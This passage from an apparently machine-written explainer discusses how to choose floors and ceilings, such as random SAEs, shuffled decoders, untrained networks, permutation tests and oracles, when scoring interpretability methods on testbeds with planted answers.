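# Baselines and upper bounds for testing interpretability methods on models with known answers

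## Testbeds with known answers, and why a score needs reference points

An interpretability method takes a neural network and returns a description of what the network has learned or how it arrives at its outputs. To find out whether a method works, researchers run it on a testbed, which is a model or dataset whose inner structure they know because someone planted it there. They score the method by how much of the planted structure it recovers. That score is hard to interpret without knowing the score of a procedure that cannot have found the structure and the score of a perfect answer. Researchers have not agreed on which comparisons to run on a testbed before publishing a method's result.

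### What the methods look for

A language model handles text in short pieces called tokens, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google used in much of this research, each activation has 2,304 numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 2,304-dimensional space. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a feature as a geometric structure in that space whose activation predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. Most practical methods make the simpler assumption that a feature is a single direction, and that the activation extends further in that direction when the concept is more strongly present.

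Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree. It is 1 when they are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions, but many researchers suspect that networks store far more features than that, in directions that overlap slightly. They call this superposition. It would help explain why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, although Barez and colleagues note that such neurons can arise without it.

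A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a film review is favourable, from a network's activations alone. High accuracy shows that the activations contain this information, but not whether the network uses it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works without labels. It is a second, smaller-purpose network that rewrites each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

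x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

Each unit of the SAE is called a latent. The encoder computes the strength zⱼ with which latent j fires, which is usually zero. When the latent fires, it adds its decoder direction dⱼ, scaled by zⱼ, to the sum. The term b is a constant offset. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction from few active latents. Researchers hope that the decoder directions will be the network's own features.

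Other methods look for circuits, which are subsets of the network's parts, and the connections between them, that carry out a particular task. These methods commonly give every connection, or edge, an importance score and keep the highest-scoring ones. If the true circuit is known, one can grade the ranking by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen edge inside the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside it. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5 on average.

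### Why real models have no answer key

Engineers choose a model's architecture, data and training objective, but its features and circuits emerge from training, and nobody has a record of what they are. Chanin (2026) explains in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that this is why SAE research relies on proxy metrics, such as whether a few latents are enough to classify texts by language or by the profession they describe. An SAE could score well on such a metric even if the directions it finds are not the network's own.

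Circuit research has a similar difficulty. The main evidence for a proposed circuit is that it correctly predicts what happens when researchers alter the network's activations. But researchers can define a correct prediction in several ways and switch a component off in many ways, and Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH* that these choices give different results. Checking which protocol can tell true circuits from false ones requires some circuits already known to be true. Even a successful intervention can miss part of how a model represents a concept. Barez and colleagues give the example of a direction that makes a model more or less likely to refuse requests. The model may also represent refusal in other places, which the experiment would not reveal.

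### The main kinds of testbed

One way to get a model with a known answer is to write its circuit by hand. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short, readable programs into the weights of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. One of its programs computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. The compiled model does this with one working attention head and one working feed-forward layer, and every dimension of its internal state has a label. Tracr models are less realistic than trained networks because most of their weights are zero and none of their features are in superposition. A method could therefore succeed or fail on them for reasons that would not carry over to a trained network.

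Gupta and colleagues addressed this with InterpBench, a set of 86 small transformers that learn a planted circuit by gradient descent. During training, the researchers swap activations between two inputs in both the reference program and the network, and penalise the network when its output differs from the program's. They also penalise it when a swap outside the intended circuit changes the output, which stops the network from computing the output outside that circuit. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on InterpBench to test whether AI agents can explain what the parts of a circuit do. Earlier work had tested only whether methods could locate those parts.

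Researchers can also test SAEs without a neural network. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generate artificial activations from 16,384 known feature directions in 768 dimensions, with each activation the sum of about 34 active features. Some features can fire only when a parent feature does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". They regard this as a lower-bound test, since an SAE that fails on data built to satisfy its assumptions is unlikely to work on a real model.

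*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) plants a rule of behaviour in each of 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, finetuning them to make yes-or-no decisions according to a decision tree that depends on one to four of ten named fields. An AI agent sees ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of an interpretability tool, and must predict the others. The answer key is looser than Tracr's because it lists the fields and thresholds that determine the output, but Zhong and colleagues do not assume that the network stores the rule as an explicit tree.

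### Why a useless method seldom scores zero

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, built activations by adding about 20 of them at a time, and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents on those activations. They scored the recovery of each true feature by its cosine similarity with the nearest decoder direction. The average of such scores over all features is called mean max cosine similarity, which *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) credits to work by Sharkey and colleagues in 2022.

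Somebody could skip the training and submit 3,200 random directions of length 1. If we rotate the coordinate system so that one true feature lies along the first axis, the feature's cosine with a random direction is that direction's first coordinate. The squares of the 100 coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/100, and the cosine has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives the general rule, a standard deviation of 1/√d in d dimensions, as a baseline for comparing text embeddings.

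A typical random direction therefore tells us nothing about the feature. But the score keeps only the best of 3,200 attempts. For p draws from a normal curve with standard deviation σ, the largest is on average about

σ × [a − (ln ln p + ln 4π − 2γ) / 2a], where a = √(2 ln p) and γ ≈ 0.577.

With p = 3,200, a is 4.02 and the bracket is 3.59, so the best match is about 3.6 standard deviations from the mean, at a cosine of 0.36. Cosines in 100 dimensions have slightly thinner tails than the normal curve, which lowers this to about 0.35. As a check, *Rank-Extreme Association of Gaussian Vectors and Low-Rank Detection* (Zhang, 2013) gives a large-sample upper bound for the best match when opposite directions also count. The bound is √(1 − p^(−2/(d−1))), or 0.39 here.

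A random dictionary, which contains no information about the features, scores roughly a third, where a perfect score is 1. A trained SAE that averages 0.5 would look half right but would have covered less than a quarter of the distance from the random score to a perfect one.

The chance score also depends on the size of the testbed, so raw scores are hard to compare between papers. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained SAEs on 256 planted features in 64 dimensions and found median best cosines between 0.47 and 0.73 across ten settings, with nearly perfect reconstruction but no complete recovery in 200 runs. By the same kind of calculation, random directions would score about 0.34 with 256 latents, the size used in nine of the ten settings, so the lowest trained median is only 0.13 above chance. In SynthSAEBench's 768 dimensions,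 the standard deviation of the cosine between random directions falls to 0.036, and a random direction's best match among the 16,384 features is only about 0.15, even if opposite directions count as matches.

The method for turning cosines into a score matters as much. Korznikov and colleagues also count the features whose best cosine exceeds 0.8. A random dictionary in 100 dimensions would essentially never pass that threshold, so it scores zero on this count. When all features were equally frequent, one popular SAE design passed the threshold for only 3 of 3,200 features, even though its reconstructions captured about two thirds of the variance in the activations. A drawback of thresholds is that they treat a near miss and a random match alike.

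Circuit scores have a different zero point, since a random ranking of edges has an expected AUROC of 0.5. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained an InterpBench-style model with a known circuit and ranked its edges with a range of methods. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.81. Random importance scores got 0.44, presumably because a small model and few random draws leave room for luck. Edge activation patching, which measures the effect of each edge exactly instead of approximating it, got 0.28. Mueller and colleagues suspect that they ran it on too few examples, and add that measuring edges one at a time may miss their combined effects. Without the random baseline, a reader might mistake 0.28 for a weak positive result.

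A random control is sometimes a better reference point for an AUROC than 0.5, the score expected from guessing. Random directions through real activations often do better than guessing because they still pick up some of what the activations contain. On one test, *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of language models that predict clinical-trial outcomes, reports an AUROC of 0.76 for 162 SAE features and 0.71 for 162 random directions. The SAE features score 0.26 above chance but only 0.05 above the random directions. On a harder test of the same two sets, 25% of the SAE features and 4% of the random directions passed, so the narrow gap may be due more to the first test than to the SAE.

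### Five candidate reference points

A reference point is the score of a procedure whose quality we know in advance. The score is a floor if the procedure should be unable to recover the planted structure, and a ceiling if the procedure has the answer or comes as close to it as the data allow. Four of the usual reference points are floors.

An untrained network has the same architecture as the trained one but random weights, so nothing a method finds in it can come from training. A random dictionary is an SAE, or a plain set of directions, in which random values replace some or all of the learned ones. For a shuffled-label control, the experimenter reassigns the labels at random and retrains the same probe to measure how much it can fit when there is no pattern to learn. An input-only predictor predicts the testbed's known answer from inputs, outputs or their statistics, without using the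 model's internals.

The usual ceiling is an oracle, a stand-in method that the testbed's builders construct directly from the planted answer.

### Three views on what to require

The simplest policy is to use one fixed suite of controls for every testbed. Chanin's audit of SAE metrics shows what such a suite could look like. It scored three deliberately damaged SAEs and a perfect oracle alongside 35 trained SAEs on SynthSAEBench activations. If everyone runs the same controls, scores become easier to compare across papers, and authors can't choose weak baselines. The choice of whether to include an untrained network would also be the same for every method tested.

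Others propose choosing the control to match the claim being tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which standard analyses found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. Its AI counterpart is a probe that predicts the sentiment of film reviews with nontrivial accuracy from a language model with random weights. The paper proposes comparing results against a null model, a randomised version of the system that keeps some of its properties and destroys the one under study. Options include full randomisation, re-initialising a single block and using partly trained checkpoints, and each rules out a different explanation. An untrained network suits the claim that training produced a feature, but re-initialising only one layer would better suit the claim that this layer produced it.

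Zhong and colleagues have the more practical worry that a method may find real structure and still be useless because a simpler one gets the same answer. Pando therefore compares each tool with an agent that sees the same ten decisions but no tool output. When the model had learned to explain its rule faithfully, simply prompting it matched or beat every tool. On this view, a testbed should require a comparison with the simplest method that could plausibly do the job. Beating an untrained network would count for little, since nobody would have used one instead.

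## The case for one fixed set of controls on every testbed

A fixed set of controls makes papers comparable, rules out weak baselines, and takes few resources to run. It also lets researchers test the metric itself, which they cannot do by comparing one new method with another. The drawback is that the set will sometimes include a control that a particular study doesn't need.

### Cost, comparability and weak baselines

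Many controls need no training. Shuffling the decoder of an SAE takes a line or two of code, so nearly all the time and money goes into scoring the result. Chanin's audit of six SAE metrics, the best worked example of this approach, reports 20 to 40 minutes on one H100 graphics processor for each of four metrics, and 5 to 15 minutes for a fifth. The sixth depends mostly on calls to a commercial language model, which cost about $30 for five runs on each of four SAEs. Scoring one damaged SAE on the first five metrics should therefore take three hours at most, whereas training a single SAE on 1.5 billion tokens took about 12 hours.

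Some floors need no experiment at all. Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, look at models that predict whether a given protein binds to a stretch of DNA. Each such protein recognises a short pattern of letters, called a motif. Attribution methods rate how much each letter of the input matters to the prediction, and researchers check whether the highest-rated stretch overlaps the motif. If the motif has L letters and the model reads a window of N, a stretch placed at random overlaps the motif by an average fraction of

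L / (N − L + 1).

The chance level varies from task to task, as it does for the cosine scores of random dictionaries. With a window of 512 letters, it ranges from 0.012 to 0.043 across 268 proteins, depending only on the length of the motif. A raw score of 0.04 is about chance for the protein CTCF and twice chance for the protein MAX. For two other proteins, Han and Kim measured overlaps of 0.009 and 0.013. Motifs tend to sit near the middle of the window, and adjusting for this puts the chance level at about 0.05 for both proteins. The method had therefore recovered nothing, even though the raw scores look like faint successes.

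A shared list of controls helps only if the suite also fixes the datasets and settings that papers use to compute their scores. Automated interpretation, one of the most popular SAE metrics, uses two language models. One writes a description of a latent from texts that activate it, and the other uses the description to predict where the latent will activate. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text collection, the random sample of examples, the model that writes the descriptions and the descriptions' wording. Together these choices explained more of the variance in scores than the SAE's architecture did, for both language models and all four scoring methods tested. In one case the random sample alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the architecture for less than 7%.

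Authors can also weaken a baseline without meaning to. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025), a set of guidelines from a network of researchers who study automated algorithm selection and tuning, recommends a random baseline in most cases because it is simple to run. It also recommends that a baseline ideally get as much tuning as the method under study, which is easy to neglect. An SAE with random weights may fire far too often or too rarely until somebody adjusts its thresholds. Without that adjustment, it could lose for reasons largely unrelated to its random directions. If the suite specifies both the control and its tuning, authors don't have to make these choices themselves.

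### Chanin's audit on artificial activations

A control whose quality is known in advance can reveal a bad metric. If a metric gives a high score to a deliberately broken SAE, a high score for a new SAE is weak evidence that the new SAE is good. Chanin applied this test to SAEBench, the standard suite of SAE metrics.

The first part of the audit used SynthSAEBench, which has 16,384 known feature directions. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on it, using five architectures at seven sparsity levels, from 15 to 45 active latents on average. Each SAE had only 4,096 latents, too few to represent every feature, and Chanin assumed they would represent roughly the 4,096 most frequent ones. Chanin measured each SAE's true quality in two ways. The first was the average cosine similarity between decoder directions and the true features paired with them. The second was whether each latent fires when its best-matching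 feature is present.

Chanin then added four SAEs of known quality. Three were damaged versions of a trained SAE that had about 25 active latents:

- an SAE with random weights;
- an SAE with random weights whose threshold Chanin tuned until about 25 latents fired, to match the original's sparsity;
- an SAE with all its learned weights but with the rows of the decoder shuffled, so that each latent fires at the right time and then writes some other latent's direction.

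The fourth was an oracle. Its decoder holds the first 4,096 true directions and its encoder returns each feature's true strength, so it scores 1 on both measures of true quality by construction.

The tasks also had controls, some of which used features outside the first 4,096. A good metric should not give an SAE credit for these features. The controls exposed a problem with targeted probe perturbation (TPP), a metric that deletes the latents most closely tied to one class, such as a profession, and checks whether this harms a probe for that class more than probes for other classes. At its standard setting, TPP had a rank correlation of −0.03 with true decoder quality on features that the SAEs should have learned, and +0.42 on features that they should not have learned.

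Chanin left the damaged SAEs and the oracle out of these correlations. Including them would have made the metrics look better, because random weights are easy to tell from trained ones. On a variant of the artificial data with rarer features, scores from one sparse-probing task had a correlation of 0.68 with true quality across five trained SAEs and the four controls, but zero across the trained SAEs alone. Five is a small sample, but the example shows a limit of any floor, since a metric can separate trained SAEs from random ones and still fail to rank the trained ones.

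### Damaged SAEs on a real language model

Automated interpretation needs real text, and another SAEBench metric, RAVEL, needs a real language model. RAVEL tests whether changing an SAE's latents can edit one fact without affecting others. For example, a successful edit might change the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, while its answer for the language Parisians speak remains French. To cover these metrics, Chanin took an openly available SAE for Gemma-2-2B with 16,384 latents, about 125 of which fire at a time, and made two damaged versions, one with a shuffled decoder and one with random weights and matched sparsity.

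Chanin ran each SAE with three random seeds on a reduced version of SAEBench, with fewer datasets for some metrics and 200 latents instead of 1,000 for automated interpretation, so the scores are comparable with one another but not with published SAEBench results. In the table, sae-probes is a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe that has learned to rely on an irrelevant attribute such as gender, deletes the latents for that attribute, and measures how much of the bias disappears.

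| Metric | Real SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights, same sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder made no difference to three of the six metrics. The RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290, almost exactly the random SAE's score, so any SAE that is useless for editing probably scores about 0.29 on RAVEL.

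The random SAE's score of 0.745 on sae-probes is more worrying because, as Chanin warns, a casual reader could mistake such an SAE for a weak but meaningful one. On ordinary sparse probing, where Korznikov and colleagues put random guessing at 0.50, the random SAE's lead over guessing is about two thirds of the real SAE's. This is partly because the probe uses the five most informative of 16,384 latents, the same selection effect that raises the best of 3,200 random directions to a cosine of 0.35. Random combinations of a model's activations also carry some information about the text.

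TPP did not detect both kinds of damage as clearly as Chanin claims. Its score was only 0.042 lower with the shuffled decoder than with the real SAE, whose score had a standard deviation of 0.029 across the three seeds. The drops on SCR and RAVEL were many times larger than the real SAE's variation between seeds.

### Why a shuffled decoder leaves some scores unchanged

Shuffling the decoder changes which direction each latent writes, but the encoder still computes the same firing strengths.

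Sparse probing picks the few latents that best separate, say, French text from other text, and trains a classifier on how strongly they fire. Automated interpretation collects the texts on which a latent fires most strongly, has a language model describe them, and compares a second model's predictions with the latent's actual firing. Neither procedure uses the decoder directions, so the real SAE and the shuffled one must get the same score, apart from small differences between random seeds.

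RAVEL does depend on the decoder. It changes some of the strengths, decodes the result into a new activation, and continues the language model's run from there. With a shuffled decoder, the edit pushes the activation in directions unrelated to the intended fact. SCR also fell to zero, which suggests that its deletions act through the decoder too.

A shuffled decoder is a useful control even though no ordinary training run produces one, because researchers do build SAEs whose encoder and decoder differ in quality. One of the baselines of Korznikov and colleagues trains an encoder around a decoder that stays random, and it scores almost as well on sparse probing as a fully trained SAE. Anyone who changes only how the decoder learns, or who wants to use decoder directions to steer a model, will learn little from an encoder-only metric. The deliberately broken SAE exposed this weakness, which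 the correlations among Chanin's 35 trained SAEs did not show. Sparse probing followed decoder quality in those SAEs, with rank correlations of up to 0.87, presumably because training shapes the encoder and decoder together.

Han and Kim found a similar fault in a common test of attribution methods. The test masks the letters that a method rates as important and measures how quickly the model's prediction falls. For the protein CTCF, the model gave an average score of 0.797 to the original sequences and 0.596 to a sequence with every letter masked, which is still a prediction that the protein binds. The score even rose for a while as more letters were masked. No attribution method could do well on such a test, and running the model once on a fully masked input would reveal this in advance.

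### The written proposals compared

Korznikov and colleagues end their paper with a checklist for anyone who claims that standard metrics show that a new SAE has learned meaningful features. It has four steps:

1. Train three partly random baselines alongside the new SAE, with the same data and settings.
2. Score the new SAE and the baselines on whichever metrics the claim relies on.
3. Use several random seeds where feasible, to confirm that the gaps are stable.
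4. Read the gap on each metric separately, without combining them into a single pass or fail.

The first baseline, the frozen decoder, keeps the decoder's random directions fixed and trains the rest of the SAE. The frozen encoder keeps its random weights fixed and trains only the firing thresholds and the decoder. The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move during training, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at or above 0.8.

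These baselines take far more compute than Chanin's. Each takes about 12 hours to train on an A100, so three baselines with three seeds each take 108 hours before any scoring. They are also harder to beat. Outscoring random weights shows that an SAE's training achieved something. If the SAE also outscores a frozen decoder, that is evidence that learning the directions mattered, which is closer to what SAE researchers usually claim. However, the checklist has no ceiling and no control like the shuffled decoder, which keeps one half of the SAE intact and so shows which half a metric depends on.

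Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomise the language model and train the SAE normally. They call for routine randomised baselines because SAEs trained on random transformers often scored about as well as SAEs trained on real ones. This control tests whether a score depends on anything the language model has learned, whereas a random SAE tests whether it depends on anything the SAE has learned. Randomising the language model requires training a new SAE for every random network. Heap and colleagues ask for strong and appropriately constructed null models but leave the details open, and they used several kinds of random weights, so a fixed suite would still have to pick one.

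Each of these proposals covers only some of the five reference points. Korznikov and colleagues use random dictionaries, Heap and colleagues use untrained networks, and Chanin uses random dictionaries and an oracle. A suite that combined all three proposals would still lack shuffled labels and an input-only predictor, so researchers could not tell whether a probe was fitting noise or whether the text alone was enough to answer the question.

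Two other checklists fill some of the gaps. Han and Kim's checklist for DNA models has four items: the model's output on a fully masked input, the chance level beside every overlap score, a test of whether the task depends on the order of the letters, and the unit of deletion when the models being compared split up DNA differently. The third item partly serves the purpose of an input-only predictor, since a task that a model can solve from the mix of letters has no motif for an attribution method to find. Van der Ben and colleagues list what a paper should state about its automated interpretation scores, including the text collection, the number of random samples and at least one measure of stability. Their list contains no floor or ceiling, but readers need the details it covers to tell whether two papers ran the same control.

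### What the five reference points mean on different testbeds

The names of the reference points transfer between kinds of testbed more easily than the experiments do. The table gives one version of each reference point for each of four kinds of testbed: those with a planted circuit, planted features, a planted property for a probe to find, or a planted rule of behaviour. Where a cell names a source, that source reports running the control or one very like it. The controls in the other cells come from applying the definitions.

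| Reference point | Circuit | Features | Probe | Rule recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Run the method on the same architecture with random weights | Heap and colleagues: train an SAE on a random language model. Impossible with artificial activations | *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*: train the probe on a network with random weights | Run the tool on the model as it was before finetuning on the rule |
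| Random dictionary | Mueller and colleagues: give each edge a random importance score | Chanin: use an SAE with random weights and matched sparsity | Chanin: train the probe on the latents of a random SAE | Give the agent random importance scores for the ten fields |
| Shuffled labels | Grade the ranking against a random set of edges, as many as in the true circuit | Compare the latents with true firing records in shuffled order | Reassign the labels at random and retrain the probe | Shuffle the yes-or-no answers among the ten examples |
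| Input-only predictor | Guess the circuit from the task and the layout of the architecture | Classify the texts from their words. No equivalent with artificial activations | Train a classifier on the text itself | Zhong and colleagues: show the agent the ten decisions without tool output, or copy the answer of the most similar example |
| Oracle | Rank every planted edge first, for an AUROC of 1 | Chanin: use the true directions and true strengths | Read the property from the place where the builders planted it | Give the agent the planted decision tree |

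Some controls are impossible or redundant on certain testbeds. SynthSAEBench generates activations without a network, so it cannot have an untrained-network control. In circuit testbeds, grading against a random set of edges and ranking the edges at random both have an expected AUROC of 0.5, so running both would add little.

Rule recovery has the opposite problem, with several candidates for one cell. Zhong and colleagues built their decision trees so that each answer comes up between 40% and 60% of the time. Always giving the more common answer can therefore be about 60% accurate, which is a lower floor than the one set by an agent that studies the ten examples. They also ran a program that samples decision trees consistent with the ten examples and takes a majority vote among them. The program is given the type of rule but not the rule itself, so its accuracy estimates how much someone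 who knows the type of rule could learn from the examples alone. An agent given the planted tree should score close to 100%, because the test uses only inputs on which the model follows its rule.

A workable version of the policy would therefore fix one list of controls for each kind of testbed. This loses little comparability, since there is little reason to compare a circuit method's AUROC with an SAE's cosine similarities.

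### Whether the list becomes a ritual

The main objection is that authors who have to run a list of controls will run it, report that they passed, and think no further. There is some evidence that this happens, and that authors sometimes recommend a control without running it. The guidelines in a 2026 position paper on genomic models by Zhou, Huang and Li require a comparison with a random baseline, but Han and Kim, who reanalysed the paper, report that its own motif scores appear without one.

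Authors can also follow a checklist exactly and still end up with a useless control. In their checklist, Korznikov and colleagues specify that the random directions for the frozen decoder should follow the spread of the model's real activations, which usually makes the baseline stronger. But in their own results for JumpReLU, a popular SAE design, on the language model Llama-3-8B, the baseline built this way explained none of the variance in the activations and scored 0.500 on sparse probing, the same as guessing. With directions drawn uniformly at random, it scored 0.685. An author who followed the checklist's first step on that model would have beaten a useless baseline and could truthfully have reported a pass.

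Judging the metrics on Gemma-2-2B by a single verdict would also be misleading. Chanin reports that SCR and TPP detect both kinds of damage, while sae-probes does not detect the shuffled decoder. Yet Chanin recommends sae-probes as the most reliable metric in the audit and advises against the other two. TPP had almost no correlation with true quality at its standard setting, and SCR ranked the perfect oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

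The best reply is to read each gap separately, which is the fourth step of the checklist. For sae-probes, the zero gap between the real SAE and the shuffled one means the score is evidence about the encoder only. The gap of 0.136 between the real SAE and the random one is the part of the score that depends on learned weights. On Llama-3-8B, anyone who looked at the baseline would notice that it was exactly 0.500. Readers can make these judgements even when the authors ran the controls without much thought, as long as the paper prints the scores and not just a statement that the method passed. Van der Ben and colleagues similarly describe passing the thresholds in their own stability check as a minimum condition for comparing papers, not a guarantee that the scores are valid.

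Reading the gaps separately does require someone to decide which gap matters for a given claim. If a paper claims that an SAE's latents detect concepts, the relevant comparison is between the real SAE and a random one on sae-probes, rather than the comparison with the shuffled decoder. A claim that people can use the latents to edit what a model believes needs to be tested with RAVEL and the shuffled decoder, and a high score on sae-probes does little to support it.

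## The case for a null model matched to each claim, with shuffled labels as the simplest example

Researchers can match a null model to a claim by stating what a finding should show, asking what else could have produced the same score, and building a model in which only that other explanation can be at work. A fixed suite of controls instead leaves readers to work out which gap in scores bears on which claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, by Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, makes the fullest case for matched null models. They treat the output of an interpretability method as a statistical estimate, which can be wrong by chance and needs testing against a stated alternative. A network with random weights is one such alternative, but they consider it a weak test. It lacks everything that training produces, so a method that beats it could be responding to any part of what the real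 model learned.

### The salmon in the scanner

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it to judge what each person was feeling. A scanner divides the head into small cubes called voxels, and the standard analysis tests each one separately for a change in signal while the photographs are on display. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed a threshold of p < 0.001, including a cluster inside the brain cavity.

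At that threshold, 8,064 independent tests of pure noise would produce about eight false positives. Neighbouring voxels share much of their noise, so false positives also tend to form clusters that look like an active region. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxel remained significant, even at a relaxed threshold of 0.25. These corrections were already standard in the software, but many researchers did not use them. In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues reported that 67 of the 260 studies from 2008 in *NeuroImage* that used this kind of analysis had no correction.

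The salmon study is only a loose analogy for work on neural networks. The salmon's signal was noise, and correcting for multiple tests removed it. But a probe that predicts sentiment from a network with random weights detects a real signal. Random weights still turn different words into different activations, so the probe can learn that the activations produced by "dull" go with unfavourable reviews. It does better than guessing, even on new reviews, and correcting for multiple tests would not change that. The mistake is to compare the probe with guessing when the claim is about what the model learned.

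### A test against randomised models

Méloux and colleagues propose a test that works for any method and any null model:

1. Choose a score that expresses the finding, such as a probe's accuracy on new examples or how closely a circuit reproduces the model's output.
2. Compute the score for the real model.
3. Build B null models that keep the architecture but destroy the mechanism in question, for instance by redrawing the weights at random.
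4. Run the whole method again on each null model and compute the same score.
5. Count the null scores that equal or exceed the real one, and calculate

p = (1 + number of null scores at or above the observed score) / (B + 1).

The added ones count the real model as a member of the group. If the real model were another random draw, it would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 scores, so it would come first with probability 1/(B + 1). With B = 20, the real model must outscore every null model to get below the usual threshold of 0.05, which gives p = 1/21, or about 0.048. If one null model matches or exceeds its score, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095, which is above the threshold.

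A test with 20 null models is valid but not sensitive. Suppose a layer of a network would outscore 98% of all randomised models. It would fail the test about one time in three, because at least one of the 20 null models would do better. With 100 null models, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.0099, and p stays below 0.05 even if up to four null scores match or exceed the observed one. The same layer would then fail only about one time in twenty.

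Testing many layers raises the same problem as the salmon study, because each extra test adds another chance of a false positive. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For the 12 layers of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, this lowers a threshold of 0.05 to about 0.0042, and p cannot get that low with fewer than 239 null models. *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2020) had already used the same formula for p to find which parts of an input matter to a model's prediction. It combined the formula with a less strict correction, which limits the expected share of false findings instead of the chance of making any.

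### Three probing results retested

Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three kinds of probe. They used 20 randomised models for each in the first version of the paper and 100 in the current one.

For sentiment, they averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 texts from film reviews and trained a linear probe at every layer. Every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but none beat the randomised models. This probe's accuracy is therefore no evidence that training taught the model to represent sentiment. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. In the first set of runs, its lead over the randomised models grew in the later layers, and a larger sample or a better way of summarising each text might turn that trend into a clear difference.

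The second task was to label each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb. The middle layers of BERT did beat the randomised models on this task, while the other layers beat only the baseline of always guessing the most common label. Earlier studies had also found that accuracy on this task peaks in the middle layers, so the part of the finding that held under the stricter comparison was also the best supported.

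The third experiment examined the well-known claim that language models contain a map of the world. Méloux and colleagues gave place names to Pythia-160m, a small open model, and trained probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe predicts. Their null models kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, and randomised the blocks that process them. The probes reached an R² of about 0.45 on the raw embeddings and about 0.38 after the randomised blocks. (The text of the paper's first version gave 0.12 for the raw embeddings, which was inconsistent with its statement that random blocks lowered the score.) The final layers of the trained model beat the randomised blocks by about 25 standard deviations in the first set of runs, although Méloux and colleagues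 describe the improvement as slight. The randomised models' scores must have varied very little, so the number of standard deviations is a poor measure of how much geography the model learned.

They conclude that the model learns to represent space beyond what its embeddings already contain. Although they argue for matching the control to the claim, the 0.38 from random blocks is slightly too easy a baseline for this one. Random blocks scramble the embeddings and make the coordinates harder to read, so a trained layer could score higher just by scrambling them less. A layer would have to beat the raw embeddings' 0.45 to show that the trained blocks add spatial information in a readable form.

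### Shuffling labels one example at a time

Shuffled labels are the simplest null model because they change only the probe's training data, not the network. Shuffling the labels and retraining the probe B times, then applying the formula, is a permutation test.

After shuffling, an activation can't help predict its label. A large probe may still memorise its training examples, but the memorised labels don't help it on new ones, so accuracy on held-out data falls to chance. The control measures chance accuracy for the particular dataset. If 90% of the reviews are favourable, a probe trained on shuffled labels will learn to answer "favourable" every time and be right about 90% of the time.

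Shuffling can also expose a mistake in the experiment. Suppose someone uses all the labels, including those of the test examples, to pick the five most informative of an SAE's 16,384 latents, and then trains a probe on those five. With so many latents, a few will match even shuffled labels fairly well by luck, and the probe will score above chance on the test examples. The experimenter will see this problem only if they shuffle the labels before choosing the latents.

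Beating this control shows that the activations carry some information about the property. Activations from a network with random weights usually beat it too, for the same reason the sentiment probe worked, so a permutation test cannot support a claim about what the model learned. It also cannot show how much of the accuracy comes from the probe rather than the activations, because even a capable probe cannot predict shuffled labels on new examples better than chance.

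### Control tasks and selectivity

To measure the probe's own contribution, an experimenter needs random labels that a probe can learn and apply to new text. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, made such labels for part-of-speech tagging, using a standard collection of English text with 45 possible tags. They gave each word one random tag, drawn in proportion to how common the real tags are, and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared. "Cat" might be labeled an adverb throughout the training and test data.

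Knowledge of grammar is no help with this task. The probe has to recognise the word from its activation and remember the arbitrary tag that goes with it. A perfect memoriser would get every test word right if it had appeared in the training data, and would have to guess the others. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

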